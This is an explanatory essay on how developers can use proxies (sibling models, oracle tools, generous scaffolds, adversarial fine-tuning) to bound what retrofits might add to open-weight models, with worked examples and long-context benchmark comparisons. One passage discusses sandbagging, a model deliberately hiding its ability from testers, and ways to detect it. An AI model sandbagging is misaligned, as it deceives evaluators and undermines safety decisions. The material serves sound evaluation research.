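# Upper-bound proxies for abilities that retrofits might add to released AI models

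## What a retrofit is and why testers need a substitute for it

A trained language model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a closed-weight model as one the public can reach only through an interface its developer runs, and an open-weight model as one anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing the weights is not enough to make a model open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition also asks for the recipe for the training data, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it looked at included one. However, people can modify a model without that recipe if they have its weights.

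Developers also cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which had more than three million downloads a month by the time of the comparison. If OpenAI stopped hosting the file, every existing copy would still work. OpenAI cannot see what people do with those copies, and users can leave off any filter it ships with the weights, because the filter is a separate program. A developer therefore has to assess the risk before publishing the weights.

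A retrofit is an ability that someone other than the maker adds to a released model, such as vision, longer context, tool use or a new style of reasoning. This goes further than removing a model's refusals, which exposes an ability the model already had. Some people who download an open model train away its refusals, and Casper and colleagues put the number of text models altered for that purpose in the thousands.

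### How others add abilities

To add vision, a builder puts a second network, an image encoder, in front of the language model. The encoder turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, and a small network called an adapter converts those lists into the form in which the language model receives words. The builder can train only the adapter and leave the encoder and the language model unchanged.

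Context extension lets a language model handle longer inputs than it was originally trained on. A model represents word order with a position signal. When an input is too long, the signal takes values outside the range used in training, and the output degrades badly. Context extension rescales the signal to keep it within that range, often with a little further training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes using one such method, YaRN, to extend the models' context to 131,072 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Outsiders can apply the same published method to a model whose developer stopped at a shorter length.

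Tool use depends on a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, store information, retry failed steps and split up work. The model can only produce text, so the scaffold finds requests in an agreed format (such as a search query or a few lines of code), carries them out and adds the results to the model's input. Some training on examples of this process makes the model's tool use far more reliable.

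New reasoning behaviour usually comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts, which tends to favour long step-by-step working. A single example can be enough to start the change. *GLM 5.2 With Vision*, by Baseten, a company that hosts open models, describes adding vision to GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai. After a first round of training on short questions and answers, the model had stopped reasoning when it received an image. The first four batches of reinforcement learning, 512 examples each, contained no reasoning. The fifth contained one instance, and the update from it was enough to make the behaviour start spreading.

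The same case shows how soon a retrofit can follow a model's release and how few new parameters it can need. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Baseten had its vision version the following month. The download page, *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, lists 49.5 million newly trained parameters alongside a 744-billion-parameter language model whose weights are byte-for-byte unchanged. A separate retrofit, *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, also adds vision but uses an image encoder from a different model family, Google's Gemma 4. Z.ai did not help design either retrofit.

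### Why an ordinary test score is a lower bound

In an evaluation, testers give a model tasks and count its successes. A success shows that the model can do the task, at least if the answers did not leak into its training data. A failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, been given a poor prompt, or lacked a tool that the task required. Elicitation is testers' effort to overcome such obstacles and see the model's full ability.

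Small differences in test setup can change a model's scores, even when the testers are careful. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics questions, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that contains only a request for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI also notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators' results, and it suspects differences in prompt, scaffold and token budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives a larger example of under-elicitation, or failing to draw out a model's full ability: in the first results from the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited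 only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a classic kind of memory bug.

Refusals also lead tests to underestimate what a retrofitted model could do. Before measuring the capabilities of the closed American models, CAISI switched off their external safeguards so that blocked requests would not count as inability, but it left in place the refusals trained into each model. It calls its findings on how readily GLM-5.2 assists with misuse a lower bound, because they cover only prompting and anyone who has the weights can remove refusals by other means.

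### Why a release decision needs an upper bound

A threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it must add extra safeguards or not release the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses one. The developer works out the level of capability that makes serious misuse possible and matches it to a score on a set of tests. If a model scores below that, the developer can make an "inability argument" that the model cannot do the harm, so no mitigations are necessary.

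Suppose the threshold is 70 points and the model scores 50. Since 50 is a lower bound, the model's real ability could be 55 or 75, so the inability argument is incomplete. A score of 75 would have shown that the model can do the dangerous thing. An ordinary score can therefore be good grounds for stopping a release, but it is weak grounds for going ahead with one. To justify a release, the developer needs an upper bound on the model's ability that is below 70.

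Open weights make this harder, because the ability in question is that of the best version of the model that anyone will build. An upper bound here is a score that no feasible retrofit of the model would exceed on the same task, within a stated budget and period. These limits matter because someone with unlimited money could use the weights as the starting point for an entirely new model, and no test before release could bound its ability. Even with a modest budget, the developer cannot test the retrofit, because nobody has built it yet. Developers may be tempted to count the missing ability as protection, as OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss does to a small degree when it says that the text-only architecture "inherently limits applicability in visually-dependent laboratory contexts". That describes the model as released, but whether it still applies a year later depends on how well an adapter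 would work.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because no principled method exists for telling when elicitation is as good as it could be. *Safety Cases* (2024) accepts that inability arguments can be strong if the developer shows a large margin of safety, which it asks for because later changes, such as better scaffolds, might make a released model dangerous. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the first concedes that for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only what people can draw out of a model, not its full potential. That range is large but limited. The first paper is right that no test result amounts to proof, but a developer deciding on a release needs only good reason to think that the margin is wide enough.

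### The substitutes

A proxy is a system or test condition that testers examine before release in place of a retrofit that nobody has built yet. Testers choose one they expect to outperform the retrofit. If the proxy stays under the threshold, the retrofit should too, provided that the proxy is stronger on the task in question.

One candidate is a sibling model, from the same maker and of similar size and generation, with the missing ability built in. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 took only text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the model's successor was trained on a constant mixture of text and images throughout. Testers could use the newer model to estimate what vision might add to the older one, assuming that vision learned throughout training works better than vision added afterwards.

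An oracle tool is a test aid that supplies a perfect version of what a real tool would supply. For example, a tester might give the model the right document instead of a search engine that may not find it. ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests in CAISI's assessment, is somewhat similar, although its purpose is different. For each task, the model receives a vulnerable build of a browser component and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write the attack. The model therefore starts with information that a very good bug-finding tool would otherwise have to provide.

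Testers can also be generous with the scaffold, allowing more attempts, better tools or a larger budget than they expect an attacker to use. The Decoder reported on a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. Increasing the budget from two million tokens to ten million raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The researchers took this as a sign that they were still underestimating progress. The result also gives testers reason to be cautious about calling a scaffold generous, since an even larger budget might have raised the horizon further.

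In heavy fine-tuning, the developer acts as the attacker and trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in biology and hacking. With expert help, a skilled person works alongside the model during the test. A virologist, for example, might choose the questions and discard wrong answers that a novice would have believed, so that the pair does better than a novice could using the model with a future tool. The reasoning is similar to that of Shah and colleagues, who recommend giving testers of safeguards extra advantages because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers do.

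### Absolute and marginal risk

Comparing a score with a threshold assesses absolute risk, which depends on whether the model, with whatever people can feasibly add to it, crosses that threshold. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already public. If an equally capable open model has been available for months, releasing another may change very little, even if both score high. OpenAI assessed both kinds of risk for gpt-oss. It asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High", the relevant threshold in its safety framework, and separately whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

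An upper bound on the new model's abilities is enough to assess absolute risk. To assess marginal risk, the developer also needs an estimate for models already released, and a lower bound is the cautious choice for that estimate. If the proxy for the new model scores 60 and the best public model scores 55 in an ordinary test, the release adds at most five points, and less if the test failed to elicit some of the older model's ability.

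Marginal risk is not enough on its own, because each release can add a little to the one before until publicly available models pass the threshold, without any single developer having made much difference. Asking the absolute question as well guards against this.

### The position in late 2026

The gap between open and closed models bears on both kinds of risk, since it indicates how soon abilities seen in closed models will appear in weights that anyone can alter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better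 open model appears. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary by measure. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its own index, which combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, as one would expect if some developers tune their models to questions they can see. In hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. By 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest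 open model.

These comparisons take each model without later retrofits, and some of the leading open models still arrive without vision. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 as lacking native vision and treat Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra as text-only. They fitted adapters to all three. So the open model that led Epoch AI's hacking index in October was released without vision, and by the end of that month someone other than its maker had added it.

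## When a proxy is an upper bound: the argument and its conditions

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model M and has chosen a set of tasks to test, such as troubleshooting laboratory work from photographs. Let R(B, T) be the set of all versions of M that somebody could build with budget B by date T, and let S(r) be the share of the tasks that version r completes. A proxy P is an upper bound if

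S(P) ≥ max S(r), where r ranges over R(B, T).

The right-hand side is the score of the best retrofit, because one person who builds a very good version can share it with everyone else. The set includes M itself, since leaving a model unchanged takes no resources. The developer can therefore easily rule out any proxy that scores lower than M does in an ordinary test. The set grows as B or T grows, so a proxy that bounds the retrofits possible in one year may not bound those possible in three.

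Since nobody has built the retrofits yet, the developer has to use what it knows about the proxy and about how retrofits work to argue that the proxy is an upper bound.

Even the left-hand side, the proxy's measured success rate, has some error. If a proxy completes 60 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 50% to 70%. The developer should compare the top of that range with the threshold, so a threshold of 70% leaves almost no margin.

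### Five conditions

The argument for the inequality rests on an assumption that more ability never lowers a score. This is mostly reasonable, although a model can do worse with a tool it handles badly. Given the assumption, a proxy that is at least as good as the retrofit at everything the task requires will score at least as high. That breaks down into five conditions:

1. The proxy supplies every ability that the retrofit would.
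2. It supplies each one at least as well.
3. Its underlying competence in the field is no weaker than the released model's.
4. The testers elicited its full ability.
5. The claim states a budget and a date.

A proxy can lack an ability that the retrofitted model has, because a retrofit often adds more than the ability it is named for. Someone who adds vision may also add a search tool, or train the model on worked problems. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when its input included a text containing the answer. A developer that had tested only the model's own knowledge would have seen a low score, which would not have been an upper bound on what the model could do with search. It is less clear how much search would help in practice. Human novices search less effectively than experts,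 and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

Whether a proxy is at least as good as a retrofit is also an empirical question. Vision learned throughout training is probably better than vision from an adapter, but by the same reasoning, makers' own long-context models should beat community extensions, and some have not. An oracle tool is as good as possible by design, but only if its output includes everything the question depends on. A written description of a photograph, for example, might omit a detail needed to answer the question.

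Testers can check competence by giving the sibling model and the released model the same text-only questions about the field. If the sibling scores 50 and the released model scores 60, the sibling's result on images reflects both a gain from vision and a deficit in knowledge. A retrofit like GLM-5.2-Vision does not have that deficit because it keeps the original language model. Oracle tests and scaffold tests avoid the problem because they use the released model.

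Full elicitation is the hardest condition to satisfy. Shah and colleagues argue that there will always be some way to improve a model's score on a task, so there is "no clear boundary" to how much elicitation a developer should do. They aim for the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting and computing. A developer could leave a safety margin by putting in more effort than that actor would, but Shah and colleagues think this is likely too conservative and a poor use of effort. They leave the right amount open. The case for a safety margin seems stronger when the developer publishes the weights, because it decides once, while outsiders can keep trying to raise the score until T.

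The five conditions are sufficient for a bound, but a proxy can sometimes provide a bound without meeting all of them. If the bound states a budget B and a date T, the developer only has to match the best effort that B can buy by T. A proxy with a large advantage in some ability can also fall somewhat short on elicitation and still outscore every retrofit, but the developer has no way to know how far short it has fallen.

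OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for testing with the best scaffolds available, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and fine-tuning if the company will release the weights. It still treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and it commits OpenAI to reassessing its evaluations as techniques improve. Once the weights are published, however, reassessment can only reveal that the release was a mistake, because the company can't reverse it.

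A model might also hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that behavioural testing cannot rule this out. A tester can grade only the differences it can perceive, so a model that perceives at least as finely as the tester can work out what a weaker model would answer, give the same answers, and be indistinguishable from it by behaviour. A model cannot fake an ability it lacks in this way, because it must treat two inputs alike if it cannot tell them apart, and a tester who can tell them apart will notice. Without the model's cooperation, testing can therefore establish that a model draws a distinction but not that it fails to.

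This matters for proxies because the developer relies on a low score as evidence, and sandbagging would also produce a low score. However, the proof covers exact imitation, and real concealment may be less perfect. Mahran discusses published findings that adding random noise to a model's weights can expose sandbagging and that elicitation can recover locked abilities. A developer can run these checks on a proxy, but it should still list the model's cooperation among its assumptions.

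The budget and date determine what would count as a failure of the bound. The European Union's voluntary code for AI developers gives some guidance on whose resources to consider. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, risk assessment should cover, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software into which others may integrate a model and the computing resources available when it runs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an appendix to the code, under which elicitation must match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. A bound also needs figures, such as $100,000 and twelve months. Without them, when someone builds a stronger retrofit, nobody can tell whether it refutes the claim or falls outside it. One sensible choice for T is the date by which the developer expects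 other public models to have the same ability without any retrofit, because after that a retrofit of the older model adds little.

### What low and high scores mean

A low score on a valid proxy is reassuring, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because the proxy may have advantages that no real retrofit will ever have. If the threshold is 70 and a model given perfect image descriptions scores 80, the same model with the best feasible adapter might score 75, or only 55.

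Ordinary tests give a lower bound, so it makes sense to run both. If the model scores 50 in an ordinary test and the proxy scores 80, the best retrofit would score somewhere between. The developer can narrow the range by making the proxy more realistic, for example by replacing the perfect descriptions with ones from the best existing image model. But the developer can then be less sure that the proxy is stronger than anything an outsider will build.

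A low score on an invalid proxy may be worse than no score, because it looks the same as a low score on a valid one. Mistakes are also likely to favour release, because poor prompts, broken tools and half-hearted fine-tuning all lower the proxy's score. A developer that wants to release the model has little reason to look for these mistakes.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a task requires success at three steps: perceiving what a photograph shows, planning a response and executing the plan. The steps are assumed to be independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. The released model has no vision, so it guesses the content of the photograph from the accompanying text and is right with probability 0.2. It plans correctly with probability 0.5 and executes correctly with probability 0.4. It therefore completes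 the task with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04.

| Version | Perceiving | Planning | Executing | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Proxy: perfect perception | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Retrofit: vision only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Retrofit: vision and better planning | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.224 |
| Proxy: perfect perception and fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

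With perfect perception, the model would complete 0.20 of the tasks. A retrofit that perceives correctly with probability 0.8 completes 0.16, which is within the bound. If the same training also raises planning to 0.7, the retrofit completes 0.224. This is a bound violation, meaning that a retrofitted model has outscored the proxy meant to bound it. The proxy still has better perception than the retrofit but lacks its gain in planning.

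More generally, if a retrofit perceives correctly with probability q, the bound fails once its other improvements multiply the success rate by more than 1/q. In this example, 1/q is 1.25, so planning has to rise above 0.625. With q at 0.95, an improvement of a little over 5% is enough. The bound from an oracle test therefore becomes easier to exceed as adapters improve.

The developer can fix the proxy by fine-tuning the model before adding perfect perception. If this training raises the planning rate to 0.7, the proxy scores 0.28. The training doesn't need to match the outsider's exactly, since any planning rate of at least 0.56 would keep the proxy at or above 0.224.

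Independence is a strong assumption, because some tasks are harder than others at every step. Suppose that on half the tasks the model plans with probability 0.9 and executes with probability 0.7, and on the other half both probabilities are 0.1. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but with perfect perception the model completes 0.32 of the tasks instead of 0.20. A retrofit with vision alone would complete 0.256, which exceeds the bound of 0.20 that the developer calculated from the averages. The developer can avoid this error by running the whole task with the oracle tool instead of multiplying the rates for separate steps. Comparing perfect with imperfect perception then requires only that correct perception never makes the later steps go worse, not that the steps are independent.

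### Bringing out an ability and creating one

Training for vision might improve planning because the model could already plan better than its score showed, or because the training taught it something new. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that researchers should distinguish these cases. In their terms, elicitation raises the probability of behaviours a model can already reach, while creation extends what it can reach. They define what a model can reach as its "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite sampling, search and training. Without the word "practically", almost any behaviour would count as accessible, since a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability.

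Elicitation alone can produce large jumps, as the mathematics of a common training method shows. Developers often train a model to earn reward while penalising it for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A rare response overtakes a common one when its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it was. For a response that was 10,000 times rarer, that logarithm is about 9.2. Because the effect is exponential, a modest change in reward or in β can turn a response that testers almost never saw into the usual one.

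A developer can look for such rare successes by sampling many times and checking every answer. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts will succeed. So a proxy that counts a problem as solved when any of 3,000 attempts succeeds gives a rough upper bound on what training could achieve by making existing successes more common. The proxy will miss many successes that are much rarer than one in a thousand, and an attacker with a larger sampling budget could find some of those and train on them.

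Repeated sampling is a much weaker test when a problem needs a long chain of unlikely steps, which Li and Liu call a barrier. If a problem takes ten steps and each succeeds one time in ten, a complete attempt succeeds once in ten billion. But a scaffold that could detect a good step and continue from it would need only about a hundred tries at individual steps. A retrofit that adds this kind of search could solve problems that the model never solved in millions of separate attempts, so the proxy must also include search or supply the intermediate steps.

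Some abilities require information that the model does not have. A text-only model never receives an image's pixels, so even the most thorough fine-tuning on text does not give its developer an upper bound on what a vision retrofit could add. The developer needs a sibling model or an oracle tool to stand in for the missing input. Training data can also add new abilities, as when people add reasoning by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The budget B should therefore include any stronger models that will be available to copy from before T.

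The distinction between eliciting and creating abilities helps a developer choose a proxy, but it does not supply a bound. Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no unique way to estimate it, and its extent depends on the sampling method, the scoring and the computing budget. A developer therefore cannot measure its limits and assume that everything beyond them is out of reach. Most of the retrofits that matter here add tools, inputs or information, so they at least partly create abilities, and elicitation tests are weakest for retrofits of that kind.

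### Checking a proxy against past retrofits

Casper and colleagues consider it an open question which modifications a developer should use to estimate the worst case, and they note that testing all of them would take too much computing. The developer can get some further evidence from a backtest, in which it takes models that others have already retrofitted, runs the proxy that would have been available before each release, and counts how often the best retrofit scored higher than the proxy.

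Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked an upper bound against results in this way in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They found that fine-tuning-based tests gave conservative estimates for weaker kinds of attack. The tests matched or exceeded the best of these attacks on 64 of 65 variants of one small model, and a private method on 60 of 65. For retrofits, too, a developer should expect more violations from methods that nobody considered when choosing the proxy.

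A backtest is easy to get wrong. The developer should choose the comparisons before looking at the scores and use only tools that existed at the time of release. Both systems should do the same tasks and be scored the same way. The developer also has to look for the best retrofit, since the first one on a download site may be mediocre, and anyone who built a dangerous version may not have published it. Proxy results from before release are scarce, so most backtests will have to reconstruct the proxy afterwards. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

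Small backtests are also weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose a developer makes ten independent comparisons and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.26. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 26%. A single violation in the ten comparisons would raise this limit to about 39%. With no violations, 30 comparisons would lower it to about 10%, and it would take 59 to get below 5%.

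These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, which is likely false here. Ten benchmarks run on one retrofitted model are closer to one comparison than to ten, because the same adapter and language model affect all of them. If ten results come from three model families, and results within each family rise and fall together, there are effectively three comparisons, and a record with no violations would be compatible with a violation rate of 63%. Retrofitting methods also improve, so even a long record may overstate the proxy's reliability.

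### What a safety margin adds

With a safety margin of m points, the developer releases the model only if the proxy's score plus the margin, S(P) + m, is below the threshold. The margin covers sampling error and small failures of the five conditions. In the invented example, the violation was 2.4 percentage points, so a margin of three points would have covered it. But if training had raised planning to 0.9 instead of 0.7, the retrofit would have scored 0.288, which is 8.8 points above the proxy. The developer could not have known from the oracle test which violation to expect.

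The developer therefore has to set the margin using data on how far past retrofits exceeded their proxies. Suppose it uses the largest excess in n independent past comparisons. If the new case resembles the old ones, the chance that it exceeds the margin is at most about 1 in n + 1, or 9% with ten comparisons. To reduce this to 1%, the developer needs 99 comparisons.

Bank regulators already size a margin this way. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank estimates a loss each day that it should exceed on only 1% of days. It then compares its estimates with its results over 250 trading days and counts the exceptions, which are days when the loss was larger than estimated. An accurate model would produce two or three on average. With up to four exceptions, the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement is 1.50. It rises in steps from 1.70 at five exceptions to 2.00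 at ten or more, when the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. A day with missing figures counts as an exception. That rule would suit retrofits too, since a developer could otherwise leave out comparisons that were inconvenient to run. But banks have far more data, and a supervisor can raise a bank's capital requirement after a bad year, while a developer has to fix its margin before the release.

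No reasonable margin makes up for poor elicitation. Shah and colleagues cite work that used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to improve results on the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2 by up to twenty times. A gain of that size would raise a score from 5% to 100%, and a margin large enough to cover it would rule out almost any release.

Developers also express margins as time or computing power. Shah and colleagues describe safety buffers measured in months or in "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for gains in efficiency. The developer picks a test result that indicates the model is still one buffer away from the threshold, which leaves time to prepare safeguards. This works while the developer holds the weights, because it can test again before the buffer runs out. For an open release, the buffer set at release has to cover the whole period up to T.

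## Community context extensions compared with makers' long-context models

For long context, the natural proxy is a sibling model that already has a long input window. Outsiders have extended the context of several released models whose makers also published long-context models. Comparing the two shows whether the maker's model would have been an upper bound, and in some cases it would not have been. The best-documented cases involve Meta's Llama 3 family, from 2024. These models are far weaker than current ones, but because a retrofit has outperformed a well-funded maker's sibling model, a developer cannot assume that its own sibling is stronger than a retrofit would be.

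### How builders extend context

In most open models, the position signal is rotary position embedding (RoPE). A model compares words using vectors of d numbers, which RoPE treats as d/2 pairs. For a word at position m, it rotates pair number i by the angle

m × b^(−2i/d), where i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1.

The constant b is the RoPE base. When the model compares two words, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and so on how far apart they are. Higher-numbered pairs turn more slowly. In Llama 3, b is 500,000 and d is 128, so the slowest pair turns only about one degree over the model's original window of 8,192 tokens. Over 65,536 tokens it would turn about nine degrees, mostly outside the range used in training.

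A larger base slows the rotation. To lengthen the window by a factor t, a common rule multiplies the base by t^(d/(d−2)), which slows the slowest pair by exactly that factor. For an eightfold extension of Llama 3, the rule gives a base of about 4.1 million, and the slowest pair still turns about one degree over the whole window.

The rule gives only a starting value for the base. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 5 billion tokens with a 64K window (K here means 1,024 tokens), varying only the base. The model averaged 29.1 on a set of long-input tasks with the original base, 48.7 with the rule's value of 4 million, and 54.6 with 8 million. A developer who tested a retrofit only at the rule's value would have underestimated its performance by about six points.

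Changing the base without further training works much less well. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Llama 3 70B altered this way, and its average score fell from 56.2 with inputs of 32K tokens to 41.3 at 64K and 2.1 at 128K. Builders therefore continue the model's training on long documents. Gao and colleagues found that books and whole code repositories were good sources, and that the best mixture was 60% long documents and 40% short ones. Training on long documents alone made the model worse even at long tasks after instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers).

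### What RULER and HELMET measure

Most of the comparisons come from two benchmarks. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial tasks that can be generated at any length. In the retrieval tasks, the model must find one or more facts planted in a long text, sometimes among similar decoys. In other tasks, it must follow a chain of variable assignments, list the most common words, or answer a question when the relevant paragraph is hidden among irrelevant ones. Each of the 13 tasks has 500 examples at every tested length from 4K to 128K tokens, and the score is the average accuracy.

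HELMET is closer to what people use long inputs for. It has seven categories:

- recalling a planted item;
- answering questions from retrieved passages;
- ranking passages by relevance;
- learning a classification task from many examples in the input;
- answering questions about a book or script;
- summarising novels and legal documents;
- writing answers with citations.

Yen and colleagues built the HELMET benchmark partly because they distrusted artificial tests such as RULER. Across 35 models, the ranking by RULER's average score had a mean correlation of 0.75 with the rankings on realistic categories. That correlation is useful, but a model could still do well on RULER and badly on realistic tasks, or the reverse.

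### Llama 3 70B: the sibling loses at the longest inputs

Gradient, an AI company, extended Llama 3 70B to a context window of one million tokens. Meta's own long-context model, Llama 3.1 70B, has a window of 128K tokens. Hsieh and colleagues tested both on RULER, along with Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

| Input length | Gradient's Llama 3 70B (retrofit) | Llama 3.1 70B (sibling) | Llama 3.1 8B |
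|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 95.1 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| 8K | 94.4 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| 16K | 90.8 | 95.4 | 91.6 |
| 32K | 85.4 | 94.8 | 87.4 |
| 64K | 80.9 | 88.4 | 84.7 |
| 128K | 72.1 | 66.6 | 77.0 |

The maker's long-context model is an upper bound on the community extension's score at every length up to 64K, where it leads by 7.5 points. At 128K the extension leads by 5.5 points, so the bound fails. Each score is based on 6,500 examples, so sampling error is about one point and can't explain the gap.

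The retrofit won because its sibling's score fell faster as inputs got longer. The retrofit's own score also fell steadily and finished below that of an 8B model. The sibling dropped 22 points between 64K and 128K, so it looks like a weak proxy at 128K. HELMET gives some support for this reading. At 128K, Llama 3.1 70B scored lower than the 8B model on recall, on questions about retrieved passages and on learning from examples, although its overall average was still higher.

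However, the size of the violation depends on who ran the test. Gao and colleagues measured 75.8 for Llama 3.1 70B on RULER at 128K, about nine points more than Hsieh and colleagues had. That would put the sibling back above Gradient's 72.1, but the comparison isn't fair, because Gradient's model might also have scored higher in Gao and colleagues' setup. It is safer to conclude that the sibling offered no dependable margin at 128K. A developer that tested both of Meta's models and took the higher score would have had a bound of 77.0, which the retrofit did not reach.

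### Llama 3 8B: a university team beats Meta on HELMET

Gao and colleagues at Princeton University made ProLong by extending Llama 3 8B to a 512K window. They trained it on 20 billion tokens with a 64K window and then on another 20 billion with a 512K window, raising the base each time. This took about 14,400 Nvidia H100 hours, or $36,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, not counting the experiments that led to the recipe. Meta used 800 billion tokens for the same stage of Llama 3.1.

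On HELMET at 128K, ProLong averaged 49.4 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46.5. The retrofit led in six of the seven categories:

| Category | ProLong 8B (retrofit) | Llama 3.1 8B (sibling) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Questions on retrieved passages | 63.2 | 59.5 |
| Learning from examples | 86.5 | 83.9 |
| Ranking passages | 22.5 | 14.0 |
| Questions on books and scripts | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| Summaries | 29.2 | 27.0 |
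| Citations | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Llama 3.1 70B, a model from the same family that is almost nine times as large, averaged 49.7. Even that very generous proxy would have left a margin of only 0.3 points.

ProLong's average may somewhat overstate its general long-context ability. Gao and colleagues used tasks from six HELMET categories to choose their recipe, and several of them also helped to write HELMET. ProLong lost only on citations, the one category they left out during development. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting to the chosen tasks. The result is still useful to a developer looking for an upper bound, because an attacker who cares about one kind of task would also tune a retrofit for that task.

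Results on other tests are mixed. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.3 on RULER at 128K and ProLong scored 71.9, although they consider RULER too narrow to be reliable. They also report results from NoCha, whose creators ran the models. In NoCha, a model must judge pairs of contradictory claims about recent novels and gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing would give 25%. On books of under 75K tokens, ProLong scored 28.4% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.3%. On books of 75K to 127K, both scored about 17%. At 128K, Llama 3.1 8B would therefore have been a valid proxy for ProLong on RULER but not on HELMET.

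### Mistral 7B: a much larger violation

The results in Yen and colleagues include another pair, which gets less attention. MegaBeam is a version of Mistral 7B that a team at Amazon extended to 512K. Mistral's own long-context models of roughly that size are Ministral 8B and the somewhat larger Mistral Nemo 12B, both with a claimed window of 128K. They are a looser match than Llama 3.1 is for Llama 3, because they are not simply longer versions of the same model. These are the HELMET averages, with the Llama pair for comparison:

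| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProLong 8B (retrofit) | 54.4 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | 54.3 | 52.3 | 52.0 | 46.5 |
| MegaBeam 7B (retrofit) | 50.6 | 49.2 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 53.0 | 47.7 | 28.5 | 24.2 |
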